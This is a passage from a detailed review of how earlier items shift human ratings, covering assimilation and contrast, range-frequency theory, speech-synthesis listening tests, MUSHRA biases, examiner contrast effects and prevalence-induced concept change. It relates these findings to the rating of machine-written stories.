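Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, tried to measure both influences at once. Twenty-five women rated the attractiveness of 80 male faces, twice over, on a scale from 1 to 8. Another 26 people had already rated the faces in random order, which gave each face a baseline value. The researchers then fitted this equation for each participant:

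score now = constant + b₁ × value of this face + b₂ × previous score + b₃ × value of previous face + error

On average b₁ was 1.09, b₂ was +0.21 and b₃ was −0.23, so the scores moved towards the previous score and away from the previous face. Of the 25 participants, 24 had a positive b₂ and all had a negative b₃.

These two effects almost cancel. If the previous face was one point more attractive, it would typically have received a score 1.09 points higher. That higher score raises the next score by 0.23 (0.21 × 1.09), while the face's attractiveness lowers it by 0.23. A researcher who compared only the scores given after attractive and unattractive faces would have found almost no difference. Some of the studies that report no shift may contain two opposing shifts.

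However, drift in the raters' strictness could produce the same exact cancellation even if the previous trial had no influence. A face that scores below its baseline value suggests that the rater is in a strict period, so the next score will probably be low too. Fitting the equation would then give a positive b₂ and a negative b₃. The experiment can't rule this out. Huang and colleagues describe a better design from earlier work by Pegors and colleagues, in which people judged attractiveness on one trial and the darkness of the hair on the next. This made the previous score unrelated to the previous face's attractiveness. Attractiveness ratings still moved towards the number given for the hair (assimilation) and away from the attractiveness of the previous face (contrast). Drifting strictness does not explain the contrast, though a temporary tendency to give high numbers could still explain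 the assimilation.

In further experiments, Huang and colleagues found that assimilation weakened when people spoke their ratings aloud, so part of the effect may be a habit of pressing the same key again. When faces alternated with ringtones, ratings still assimilated to the previous score but no longer contrasted with the previous item. People seem to anchor on the previous number even when it was given to a different kind of item, but to contrast only items of the same kind.

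#### A model with both effects

Petrov and Anderson (2005), in *The Dynamics of Scaling*, built a computer model called ANCHOR in which both effects come from memory. For each point on the scale the model stores an anchor, which is a record of the typical item that has received that score. (These anchors are memories, unlike the fixed examples that researchers sometimes show to raters.) A new rating takes four steps:

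1. The new item calls up an anchor that resembles it. Anchors used recently or often come to mind more easily, so the match is imperfect.
2. The rater compares the item with the anchor and corrects the score, much as a person might think "that looks like a 7, but it's too short, so 6".
3. The anchor for the chosen score becomes easier to recall next time.
4. That anchor also moves a little towards the item that has just received the score.

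The third step produces assimilation. After a rater gives a 1, the anchor for 1 is fresh in memory, and the correction for this is usually too small, so the next rating is pulled toward 1. The fourth step produces contrast with the wider set. In a batch full of gibberish, the anchor for 2 shifts to reflect worse and worse stories, until a passable story no longer looks like a 2 and the rater gives it a 3 or a 4. A story's rating can therefore fall a little because the previous story was dreadful, but rise by more because the whole batch was dreadful. The direction of the overall shift depends on which effect is stronger.

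The model predicts that if people learn the correct answer after every trial, their anchors cannot shift and only assimilation should remain. Petrov and Anderson had 24 students identify nine distances between two dots by number, with the right answer shown each time. Responses to the same distances averaged 0.14 points higher on the nine-point scale when long distances were common than when short ones were. In a second experiment, people gave ratings without feedback, and their ratings were lower when long distances were common. Story raters almost never get feedback, so on this account they should be prone to contrast.

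### When people assimilate and when they contrast

Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, offer an explanation of anchoring other than too little adjustment. They argue that a comparison brings certain facts to mind, and that those facts are still the easiest to recall when the person makes the final judgement. If the targets of the two judgements differ enough, the same facts can produce contrast instead.

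Mussweiler (2003), in *Comparison processes in social judgment*, developed this into a general account, the *selective accessibility model*. A person comparing a target with a standard starts with a hunch that the two are alike or different, then looks mainly for evidence that fits. Finding similarities moves the judgement towards the standard, and finding differences moves it away. For example, a reader who has just read several nonsensical stories and expects another will notice the next story's odd phrasing, while one who expects a change will notice its plot.

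*Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments* (Haar, 2004) tested the model on exam marking. In three experiments, participants first did a seemingly unrelated task that got them used to looking for either similarities or differences. They then graded two students in turn, the first of whom did well or badly. Looking for similarities made assimilation more likely, and looking for differences made contrast more likely. Assimilation was stronger overall. In later experiments, participants chose the questions for simulated students. They asked harder questions of a student they expected to do well, which is direct evidence of a one-sided search, although this tendency faded as participants received the answers.

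In *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison*, Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006) studied gymnastics judging using scores from the 2004 Olympics and laboratory experiments on students and experienced judges. The preceding performance influenced the next score, and the direction of the effect depended on how similar the two seemed. According to *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness*, judges who believed that two gymnasts came from the same country showed assimilation, while those who believed that they came from different countries showed contrast.

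The account is harder to test outside the laboratory. Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, found contrast in the 2012 and 2016 Games and suggested that judges of synchronised pairs habitually look for differences. That may be right, but the explanation came after the result, and a theory that allows both contrast and assimilation can fit any result unless someone establishes beforehand what the judges were looking for. The experiments by Haar and by Damisch and colleagues are stronger evidence because the researchers set the focus themselves.

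Bless and Schwarz have a similar account. A rating moves toward what people have just seen (assimilation) if they include it in their impression of the target, and away from it (contrast) if they include it in the standard they compare the target with. In a 1992 experiment by the same two psychologists, people who had been thinking about scandal-ridden politicians such as Richard Nixon trusted politicians in general less, but trusted other individual politicians more. Nixon makes politicians as a group look worse because he is one of them, but other individual politicians look better when compared with him.

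Under both accounts, a story's rating should depend on who raters think wrote the stories. The gibberish should lower the passable story's rating if raters think one faulty program wrote the whole batch, and raise it if they think ten different people wrote the ten stories. Researchers could test this by changing one sentence in the instructions.

### Does the story look better, or has the 4 changed its meaning?

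When a passable story's rating rises from 2 to 4 because it appears among gibberish, the rater may think better of the story, or may have the same opinion of it but have learned that a story with a plot gets a 4 on this task. The difference matters for correcting the scores. A calculation might recover the rater's original opinion if only their use of the scale has changed, but not if the opinion itself has changed.

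Mellers and Birnbaum describe rating as a two-step process in which the rater forms an impression of the item and then turns that impression into a number. A researcher sees only the item and the number, so ordinary ratings cannot show whether the other items changed the impression or how the rater turned it into a number.

They got round this by asking about differences. Ratings of the 12-dot and 18-dot squares lay further apart than ratings of the 60-dot and 90-dot squares on the mostly light sheet, but closer together on the mostly dark sheet. If the ratings showed how dark the squares looked, students who compared the pairs directly should also have judged the first difference larger on the light sheet and the second larger on the dark sheet. Eighty other students judged the pairs, and they put the differences in almost the same order on both sheets. The surrounding squares therefore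 seem to have affected only the numbers students chose, not how dark the squares looked to them.

The result changed in a third experiment, where 157 students had to compare unlike things by judging whether the darkness of a dot pattern exceeded the size of a circle. Everyone saw the same circles, but the range and spacing of the dot patterns varied from group to group. This time the darkness values that the researchers inferred did shift, and a pattern of 27 dots came out darker when most of the other patterns were light. Darkness and size have no natural common scale, so people apparently first judged how dark the pattern was relative to other patterns and how large the circle was relative to other circles. Scoring the overall quality of a story may be closer to this case than to comparing like things, since the rater has to weigh grammar against plot.

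Other evidence also suggests that the other items affect more than how people use the rating scale. In the colour experiments in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, people judged how similar colours were without naming or rating them. Their judgements differed between a set balanced across two colour categories and one in which 90% of the colours came from a single category. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again* reports that people's memory of an item's value depends on how densely the other values cluster around it. People cannot redefine a calorie as they can a rating category, so that shift cannot come only from scale use, though it may arise in memory rather than when people first see the number. Huang and colleagues also attribute their contrast effect to perception, partly because it disappeared when faces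 alternated with sounds.

The test with differences would partly work for stories. Two groups of readers would get the same four target stories, one weak, one passable, one good and one excellent. Both batches would also share the same worst and best story, but the remaining stories would be mostly poor for one group and mostly strong for the other. If the other stories change how good the targets seem, readers in the poor batch should see a wider gap between weak and passable, and readers in the strong batch a wider gap between good and excellent. If they change only how readers use the numbers, both groups should pick the same gap as the wider one.

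The test cannot check the half of the theory that concerns range. When gibberish stretches the range, the formula shrinks all the gaps in R by the same factor, so their order stays the same whether the change is in the reader's impression or in the numbers. The second dot experiment used the same range on both sheets, so it provides no evidence about this part of the effect.

Error marking in translation ratings can help show whether exposure to poor examples changes how raters use the scale or how they read the text. If raters who have read gibberish mark the same faults in the target text as other raters but score it higher, they are using the scale differently. If they no longer notice some of the faults, they are reading the text differently.

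## Listening tests that change which systems are rated together

Speech researchers have come closest to running the experiment that the 2021 story study lacked. They take recordings that listeners have already scored, play them to new listeners alongside different recordings, and compare the two sets of scores. Each recording is the same for every listener, and thousands are available from past speech competitions, ranging from robotic to nearly human.

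### From 187 systems down to 11

Cooper and Yamagishi began with an earlier listening test of 187 *systems*. Most were programs that turn text into speech or make one speaker sound like another, and a few were recordings of real people. Each of the 304 listeners rated one recording from every system, so they all heard the best and worst voices in the same batch.

The researchers sorted the systems by average score and ran four new tests, keeping roughly the better half of the list each time. They recruited 200 new listeners, all native English speakers. Each listener took part in only one test and heard only the systems included in it.

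| Test | Systems | Recordings of each system per listener | Listeners | Ratings per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 187 | 1 | 304 | 304 |
| Top 50% | 93 | 2 | 64 | 128 |
| Top 25% | 46 | 4 | 64 | 256 |
| Top 12% | 23 | 8 | 48 | 384 |
| Top 6% | 11 | 16 | 24 | 384 |

Each listener rated 176 to 187 recordings, so the narrower tests were no shorter or less tiring than the original. The scale ran from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good").

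In the original test, the top 11 systems received no 1s in more than 3,000 ratings. When new listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s. BC2011-G, an entry from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge, lost the most, falling by 1.28 points and finishing last of the 11. Scores at the top barely moved. The largest rise was 0.15 points, for a professional narrator's own voice.

The listeners therefore stretched the scale downwards to cover a narrower range of voices, as range-equalizing bias predicts. Audio researchers call this the "rubber ruler" effect. The stretching also separated the scores of systems that had seemed equally good in the original test. The table shows how many of the 55 possible pairs of the 11 systems differed significantly in each test. It also shows the correlation between the systems' new and old scores, where 1 would be a perfect match.

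| Test | Significant pairs among the top 11 | Correlation with original scores | Largest drop for any system in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | – | – |
| Top 50% | 11 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| Top 25% | 17 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| Top 12% | 25 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Top 6% | 25 | 0.42 | 1.28 |

Cooper and Yamagishi advise researchers to keep the range of quality in a test small if they want to distinguish between similar systems. However, a good system can then get a poor score because it is the worst of a strong group.

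The listeners did not fully adjust their ratings to the range of quality they heard. Even in the narrowest test, most ratings were near the top of the scale, with a tail reaching down to 1. Cooper and Yamagishi conclude that these listeners, who had not heard the bad systems, kept some absolute sense of quality, which they must have brought from outside the test.

The skew alone doesn't quite prove this. Five of the 11 systems were real people, so the batch leaned toward high quality, and listeners who simply gave the worst voice a 1 and the best a 5 would also have produced a skewed distribution. The size of BC2011-G's drop is better evidence. Listeners who judged the voices only against each other would have rated it close to 1. It lost 1.28 points, but its earlier score had placed it among the best 11 of 187, so its new score must have been well above 1.

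### How much of the shift comes from the batch

Cooper and Yamagishi did not repeat the full 187-system test with their new listeners, so differences between the old and new scores could come from the change of systems, the change of listeners, or both. The new listeners can't just have been stricter, because the best voices kept their scores. But they may have been more sensitive to small faults, which would have spread the systems further apart regardless of which other systems they heard. The largest drop was already 1.05 points in the top-50% test and did not grow steadily as the tests narrowed, which fits this explanation well.

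Comparing the new tests with each other avoids the problem. BC2011-G scored 0.89 points below its original score in the top-12% test and 1.28 points below in the top-6% test. Both listener groups came from the same recruitment and supplied 384 ratings per system, so the 0.39-point difference is a cleaner estimate of the batch's effect. However, it comes from only one system, and an extreme one.

The number of ratings per system can't explain the rise from 2 pairs, although more ratings do make significant differences easier to find. The top-50% test collected 128 ratings per system, fewer than half as many as the original, and still separated 11 of the pairs. Repetition is harder to rule out, because listeners in the narrowest test heard each system 16 times, while the original listeners heard it once. Someone who has heard the same voice 16 times may notice faults that a single sentence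 hides. The correction for multiple comparisons might also contribute, but the paper does not specify which comparisons the researchers counted. If they counted every pair in a test, the original had to pass a far stricter threshold, with 17,391 pairs against 55.

*Regression to the mean* may also have lowered the scores. Cooper and Yamagishi chose the top systems by their original scores, some of which were probably high by chance. Such scores tend to fall on a second measurement even if nothing else changes. As a rough estimate, if individual ratings scatter by about one point, an average of 304 of them is uncertain by about 1/√304, or 0.06 points. An error of that size could easily reorder systems with nearly equal scores, but it could not produce a drop of a whole point.

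BC2011-G may still have been a special case. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists it as 34th of 46 in the top-25% ratings, although the original test had placed it in the top 11. Cooper and Yamagishi also suspect that its first ranking was unreliable. Part of its record drop of 1.28 therefore probably corrects an original score that was too high.

Selection does not explain why the correlation kept falling, since all four correlations use the same 11 systems and the same earlier scores. A shortage of ratings does not explain it either, because the test with the fewest ratings per system had the highest correlation. However, the correlations are imprecise because there are only 11 systems. The usual 95% interval around 0.42 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.8.

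### Adding worse systems and adding better ones

The hypothesis about incoherent stories concerns adding poor items to a batch, whereas Cooper and Yamagishi removed them. Their results can still be read as the effect of adding poor items, because no listener experienced a change of batch. People who heard the top 11 systems among 176 worse ones scored the weakest of the 11 higher than people who heard the 11 alone. Read this way, the experiment supports a contrast effect, and the benefit goes mainly to the weaker of the good systems, as range–frequency theory predicts.

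The experiment is weaker evidence about a rater whose batch deteriorates halfway through, because that rater has already settled on a way of using the scale. It also didn't test anything comparable to incoherent text. Listeners can judge an old synthetic voice that buzzes or stumbles in much the same way as a good one, but a reader who has met several incoherent stories may start to read the next one differently.

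The organisers of the 2023 Blizzard Challenge included two baseline systems among the 18 teams' entries for the main task. According to one competitor's report, *The DeepZen Speech Synthesis System for Blizzard Challenge 2023* (2023), these scored so low that they "somewhat" compressed the scale for the best entries. The best three or four were tested again separately, as Cooper and Yamagishi recommend. But the second test also used a different method, so it can't show how much the baselines had compressed the first scores.

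In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) changed the top of the quality range by having listeners re-rate the 2013 Blizzard Challenge systems alongside modern ones. The older systems were the best representatives of their technologies, but their ratings fell by a full point. The modern systems sounded more natural, though still less natural than a human voice.

The two tests were nine years apart, and by 2022 many listeners had better synthetic voices on their phones. They might have marked the 2013 systems down even if the test had included no modern ones. To separate the two causes, researchers need listeners from the same year to rate the old systems with and without modern ones in the test. The same team later ran four experiments that repeated and extended the 2013 challenge. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a news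 item from the Irish research centre where two of the team work, reports that the scores were affected by the presence of both better and worse systems.

Both explanations could also apply to the fall in Tacotron 2's score from 4.53 to 3.01. Cooper and Yamagishi call this a possible case of unintentional "zooming in", in which researchers stop including weak systems as the technology improves, so each new test covers a narrower range of better systems. But the studies behind those scores differed in many other ways, including the size of the steps on the rating scale.

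### Fixed anchor items and a moving scale

The news item suggests that speech researchers rely on MUSHRA until somebody proposes a better method. In a MUSHRA test, the listener compares several versions of the same clip on one screen and scores each from 0 to 100. One version is the undamaged original, hidden among the others. Another one or two are *anchor items*, examples of known quality that every listener hears, which should fix part of the scale.

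In 2007, Zieliński and three colleagues found that scores shifted when the other clips in a test changed, even though the anchor items stayed the same. Changing the range of quality shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, and changing how the clips were distributed within the range shifted them by up to 22%. The second effect is called *stimulus spacing bias*, a tendency to space scores evenly although the items bunch together at one end.

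Zieliński (2015), in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*, repeated the spacing test with 120 people who had never taken part in a listening test. He made duller versions of a 20-second jazz-rock clip by filtering out frequencies above a cut-off, with lower cut-offs giving a more muffled sound. Each listener scored 11 versions. Six were the same for everybody, including the unfiltered original and two anchor items with cut-offs of 7 and 3.5 kHz. The other five were fairly clear for half the listeners (cut-offs from 8.7 to 12 kHz) and muffled for the rest (4 to 6.5 kHz).

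The best and worst clips got about the same scores in both batches, but the ones in between did not. The largest difference was for the 7 kHz clip, which scored 27.3 points higher among mostly muffled clips, even though it was an anchor item meant to keep scores in the middle of the scale stable.

The size of the shift is close to what range–frequency theory predicts. The 7 kHz clip was third from the bottom in the mostly clear batch and eighth from the bottom in the mostly muffled one. If listeners weigh range and rank equally, that change in rank should raise the clip's rating by 25 points.

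Zieliński had suspected that the bias came from the screen layout, since listeners who saw 11 sliders side by side might put them in order and then spread them out neatly. He gave half of each group a screen with a single slider for whichever clip they had selected. This did not reduce the bias, which was 3.6 points larger with the single slider, a difference close to statistical noise.

Some of the 27-point shift may come from excluding listeners. Zieliński discarded the data of people who failed to spot the hidden original, could not tell it from the next best clip, or were too inconsistent. This removed 16 of the 60 listeners in the mostly clear groups but only 5 of the 60 in the mostly muffled groups, so the listeners left in the mostly clear groups may have been better at hearing flaws and scored more harshly. The exclusions are unlikely to explain most of a shift this large, and earlier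 tests with experienced listeners also found maximum shifts of 22% and 17%. Zieliński tentatively suggests that experience makes listeners somewhat less prone to these shifts.

Labels on the scale do not prevent the shift either. The listeners in the 2015 experiment used a scale labelled from "bad" to "excellent". *Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests* (Balyka and Zieliński, 2025) compared scales with and without labels, again with more than 120 inexperienced listeners and two lopsided sets of clips. Unequal steps between the labels can also distort a scale, but the study found that the spacing of the clips distorted it more. A review of such biases, *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)* (Zieliński, 2016), advises researchers not to treat a number as if it meant the word printed beside it, which implies that a clip that scores 70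 is not necessarily "good".

What listeners are told about a test can also change an anchor item's score. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), which enlarges a public collection of rated audio, describes a group of listeners who scored muffled clips much lower when the clips served as anchor items than when they appeared among other muffled clips. The surrounding clips differed, but the paper attributes the lower scores to the wording of the training, which had explicitly told these listeners about "anchors". Listeners who know that a test contains deliberately bad examples may look for them and mark them down.

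Training can also help raters learn the scale, and so can the control items used to check their attention. *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) compared MUSHRA-style tests with ordinary five-point rating on three versions of a speech codec, a program that compresses speech for transmission. The five-point ratings separated the versions almost as well as the MUSHRA-style tests. The suggested reason is that listeners had heard the expected range of quality during training and heard both the original and the low anchor again among the control items.

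### Predicting the scores for a different batch

Many speech researchers now use software to estimate the scores listeners would give. They train it on scores from past listening tests, so its estimates also reflect which systems were rated together in those tests. If they train it on the 187-system test, its estimates are based on scores that listeners gave while hearing many bad voices.

One task in the 2024 VoiceMOS Challenge, a competition for these programs, was to predict the scores from Cooper and Yamagishi's narrower tests without training on any of them. Those scores were already public, so the organisers did not tell teams where the test data came from. The organisers' baseline program, trained on the original ratings, was typically off by one point for the systems in the top-25% test. Its rank correlation with the listeners' scores was 0.75 on that test and 0.61 on the top-12%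 test. The best of the seven teams reached 0.94 and 0.95 on the two tests.

*The T05 System for the VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Baba, Nakata and colleagues, 2024) describes another of the leading entries and also treats the original human scores as predictions of the new ones. For the 46 systems in the top-25% test, the two sets of scores typically differed by 0.64 points, and their rank correlation was 0.68. The 0.64 figure is a better guide to the usual size of the shift than the record drop of 1.28. The best software predicted the new listeners' ranking of these systems better than the original scores did.

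Baba and colleagues had already run their own listening test on roughly the top half of the 187 systems. Their program also takes a label specifying which listening test's scores it should predict. Its typical error for the 46 systems fell from 0.68 points with the label set to the original test to 0.21 with the label set to their own, while the correlation stayed at 0.92. They infer that range-equalizing bias mainly affects absolute scores and has little effect on the ranking.

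The first half of that inference is sound, since changing the label removed most of the error, but the second half is weaker. The label enters the program as a single number in its final layer, where it can do little except shift every prediction by the same amount, so the ranking could hardly change. The human scores are better evidence. Their rank correlation of 0.68 shows considerable reordering, though some of it is noise in the ratings. Including the original ratings in the training data did not always help. When Baba and colleagues left them out, the correlation for individual recordings in the top-25% test rose from 0.62 to 0.67.

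The competition, since renamed the AudioMOS Challenge, later revisited the subject with new recordings. *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (2025) describes a task that used synthetic speech at sampling rates of 16, 24 and 48 kHz. Higher rates can preserve more of the treble. Listeners rated the recordings from each rate in a separate test, then rated all of them together in a fourth. Teams received the scores from the three separate tests and had to predict the scores from the combined test. The design is nearly ideal for studying batches because the same recordings appear in both kinds of test, but only 20 listeners took part.

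All the teams beat the baseline, but Huang (2025) reports in *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* that many participants doubted the design because it included so few synthesis systems. Huang, who helped to organise the challenges, treats every listening test as "a unique context", with its own listeners, sentences, instructions and range of systems. A program trained on one test therefore predicts ratings under unfamiliar conditions whenever it scores recordings for another, even if its training data included every recording.

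## Experiments that change what the rater saw first

The listening tests mixed good and bad recordings together, so they can't show what happens when a rater meets a run of poor items and then something better. Medical educators have tested this directly. Examiners assess trainee doctors one after another, and a candidate might receive a higher score for following a very weak one.

### Three poor trainees, then three borderline ones

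In 2011, Kevin Eva of the University of British Columbia (UBC) and researchers at the University of Manchester ran an online experiment with 41 senior doctors in England and Wales. All had experience of a routine assessment in which an examiner watches a trainee with a patient and fills in a score sheet. The participants watched videos of first-year doctors interviewing new patients and scored each performance from 1 ("well below expectations") to 6 ("well above expectations"), with 3 meaning "borderline". According to UBC, the doctors in the videos followed scripts so that the researchers could control how good each one was.

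Participants were randomly assigned to start with three good videos (20 people) or three poor ones (21 people). Everyone then scored the same three borderline videos.

| Borderline videos | After three good videos | After three poor videos |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Judged a fail | 33 of 60 (55%) | 15 of 63 (24%) |
| Judged neither | 22 of 60 (37%) | 23 of 63 (37%) |
| Judged a pass | 5 of 60 (8%) | 25 of 63 (40%) |

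The difference in average score was 0.67 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 1.07. That may not sound like much on a six-point scale, but it made a borderline trainee almost five times as likely to get a passing score. (The university's claim that grades were 30 to 100% better after poor performances is hard to square with these averages, since 3.4 is only about a quarter more than 2.7.)

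This experiment is the cleanest test of whether poor examples make raters lenient. Both groups rated the same target items at the same point in the session, and nobody could compare two videos on one screen. The 2021 story study had none of these features. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that one group had stricter doctors by chance. The participants were experts doing a familiar job, so careless crowdwork can't explain the result.

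The experiment had no group that scored the borderline videos without first seeing other videos, so the 0.67-point difference could have come from the poor videos making one group more lenient, the good videos making the other harsher, or both.

### Adding a baseline

In *Relatively speaking*, Yeates, Cardell and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 61 clinicians to three groups, which saw the same good, borderline and poor performances in different orders. Each video came first for one group, whose scores for it were therefore unaffected by earlier videos, and second for another.

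The good performance averaged 4.36 when it came first and 5.01 when it followed the poor one. The borderline performance averaged 3.55 when it came first and 2.96 when it followed the good one. So poor examples make raters more lenient, and good examples make them harsher. A single video moved scores about as much as three videos had in the earlier experiment. The later ratings in each series suggested that the shift depends on an average of recent performances, which is close to Helson's idea of an adaptation level.

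Being shown second could itself have affected a video's score. Raters tend to avoid extreme scores early in a series, which might have lowered the good video's score when it came first. But that tendency doesn't explain why the borderline video's score, which was close to the middle of the scale, fell by more than half a point.

In an earlier follow-up, *'You're certainly relatively competent'* (Yeates, O'Neill and colleagues, 2013), one group of consultants watched videos from worst to best and another group watched the same videos from best to worst. The average score was 3.50 in the worst-to-best group and 2.97 in the best-to-worst group. Across the three experiments, the shifts ranged from 0.53 to 0.67 points. Expressed as *d*, the difference divided by the typical spread of scores, the shift was 0.52 in the 2013 experiment. In 2015, it was 1.3 for the good video and 0.7 for the borderline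 video.

Scores for the poor performance did not change significantly in either follow-up. It may have been so weak that examiners scored it low whatever they had seen before. If the same holds for stories, a batch full of gibberish would raise the scores of passable stories but not those of the gibberish itself.

### What the examiners noticed

The 2013 experiment also asked each participant what percentage of other first-year doctors would have done better on the same task. The answer averaged 43% in ascending order and 57% in descending order. An examiner can decide that a 4 now stands for a weaker performance, but a percentage of first-year doctors has a fixed meaning, so the shift can't come only from relabelling the points of the scale. It could still come from a distorted memory of what other doctors are like. Yeates and colleagues favour this explanation, concluding that examiners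 compare trainees with a poorly remembered norm that recent cases easily displace.

The examiners seem to have been unaware of this. Those who were more confident in their ratings were no less affected, and *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* (Chong, Taylor and colleagues, 2017), a review of research on examiner bias, also describes examiners as lacking insight into the effect. Confidence is only an indirect measure of awareness, though, because a doctor can be sure that one trainee was better than another and still suspect that the marks are too high.

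In the 2015 experiment the clinicians also wrote up to 200 words on each performance, and the tone of these comments shifted along with the scores. Yeates and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect is more than difficulty turning an impression into a number. They found no change in what the comments were about, but they compared only the balance between remarks on communication and on factual knowledge.

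In *Comparatively salient*, Gingerich, Schokking and Yeates examined the same comments more closely. They printed each comment on a slip of paper and asked 45 people, mostly health professionals and students, to sort the slips into piles with similar content. The sorters did not know which comments came from examiners who had already seen another video. A statistical analysis of the piles produced three or four types of comment for each performance.

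The mix of comment types changed for the two performances whose scores had shifted. When the good performance followed the poor one, more examiners wrote only praise, and fewer suggested improvements such as questions the doctor should have asked. Comments on the borderline performance changed more sharply. Most examiners who saw it first described the doctor's questions about the patient's history as reasonably thorough. Only one of the examiners who had just watched the good doctor take a detailed history wrote anything similar, and more of them complained about disorganised questions.

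These comments serve much the same purpose as error marks in a translation. Gingerich and colleagues suggest that contrast with the previous performance makes certain features stand out. If so, range–frequency theory is incomplete, because the earlier video affects what examiners notice as well as how they place it on a scale.

The evidence does not show that, because the instructions asked examiners for feedback to the trainee, not for a list of everything they had seen. An examiner who has decided that a doctor deserves a 5 may leave out a small fault they noticed. The results for the poor video, where neither scores nor comments changed significantly, add little support, because each condition had only about 20 examiners and a modest change in the comments could easily have gone undetected.

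### From scripted videos to real examinations

The scripted videos showed three clearly different levels of performance, but consecutive candidates in a real examination usually differ less. In *Are Examiners' Judgments in OSCE-Style Assessments Influenced by Contrast Effects?*, Yeates, Moreau and Eva (2015) found a contrast effect in examination records too, but it was weaker than in the laboratory, and a 2022 study by Yeates and others found only muted evidence of one. The scripted videos may be the better guide for machine-written stories, because gibberish and a passable story differ at least as much as a poor trainee and a borderline one.

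The targets were also borderline performances, whose ratings are the most likely to shift. Such a performance has both merits and faults, so an examiner can find grounds for a 2 or a 4. All of these experiments were also short. They show that one to three videos can shift a rater's judgements, but a crowdworker may read a hundred texts, and Chong and colleagues list how long the effect lasts among what researchers still need to establish.

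### When clear cases become rare

Experiments with hundreds of judgements per person come from research on how people apply categories. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and pressed a key to say whether each dot was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue side of the spectrum. That share then fell in steps to 6% for one group and stayed at 50% for the other. The students who saw fewer blue dots began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other group's judgements hardly changed.

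The researchers call this *prevalence-induced concept change*. As clear examples of a category become rare, people stretch the category to include milder ones. They found the same pattern when students judged whether computer-generated faces looked threatening, and when students played members of an ethics committee and decided on 240 research proposals. Students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals when the share of clearly unethical ones fell from a third to about 4%. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching.

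Warnings, instructions and a bonus all failed to prevent the shift. In one version, the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common. In another, they asked some students to judge each colour the same way throughout, and offered part of that group a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent participants. In the statistical model, the shift was about 30% smaller with the instruction and bonus than with no instruction, but about a quarter larger with the instruction alone. Asking raters to be consistent therefore looks like a poor safeguard, and adding a small payment for consistency looks like only a partial one.

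People became stricter about ethics when bad proposals grew rare, so they should become more lenient when bad proposals grow common. Levari and colleagues tested an increase only with dots, on 22 students. When blue dots rose from 6% to 50% of the total, the students called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. This fits the prediction, but none of the experiments increased the share of unethical proposals or threatening faces.

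#### Frequency without range

In Cooper and Yamagishi's listening tests, removing the worse systems changed both the range of quality and the share of poor recordings. Levari and colleagues changed only the share of blue dots. Very blue dots still appeared occasionally, so the range of colours stayed the same.

Range–frequency theory predicts a shift even when the range of colours stays the same. A dot 45% of the way from purple to blue is at first bluer than 45% of the dots, so its range value R and its rank value F are both 0.45. Once only 6% of the dots come from the blue side, the same dot is bluer than about 85% of them, so F rises to 0.85 while R stays at 0.45. If R and F count equally, the dot's overall value J rises from 0.45 to 0.65, and a person who says "blue" to anything above 0.5 now says "blue" to this dot.

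Widening the range of examples as one category becomes rarer can cancel the effect. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a later study by Levari in which the rare category became more extreme as it became rarer, like adding even bluer dots. This reduced or removed the shift, as the theory predicts. Adding gibberish to a batch of stories has no such balancing effect, because the changes in range and rank both favour a passable story.

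#### Replications and the role of feedback

*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two successful replications of the basic result with coloured dots. Range–frequency theory predicted the size of the shift and how it developed over time. So did a rival account, in which people keep adjusting the boundary between two answers, so the replications do not settle which explanation is right. There may be no special mechanism, because the influence of previous items and answers, which operates even when the mix stays constant, can account for the size of the shift with dots, faces and proposals.

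Telling people whether they were right reverses the effect. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered experiment in which 51 people judged dots both with and without feedback after each answer, while the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. People called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback, as in 2018, but fewer with it. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and try to compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious.

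Feedback also reversed the effect when people judged how rounded a shape was. Those who had feedback first showed no shift after it stopped, though they seem to have kept their new caution rather than returned to a neutral standard. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) extended the work to searching for a letter among similar ones. People missed more of the rare targets with feedback and reported more targets that were not there without it. Story raters seldom get feedback, so the experiments without it are the better comparison.

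In one study, women became more likely to call ambiguous female bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common. Clearer Thinking, which repeats published psychology experiments, reran the study with 201 women, compared with 419 in the original, and found no significant effect. Its researchers don't regard this as strong evidence against the idea, because the design rarely showed the key ambiguous bodies. In the last 200 trials, one of them appeared only 51 times among the 20,000 images shown to the women who saw more thin bodies. Albrecht and Spektor note that the shift seems to occur when people judge women's bodies but not men's, which would be odd if it depended only on how often each kind of body appears.

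Unlike rating tasks, these experiments also allow only yes-or-no answers. Such answers can't show whether a student who rejects a proposal thinks it is slightly or much worse than acceptable. The experiments therefore establish that the boundary of "bad" moves with the mix of items, but not how many points a passable story would gain on a five-point scale.

### Essays after strong and weak scripts

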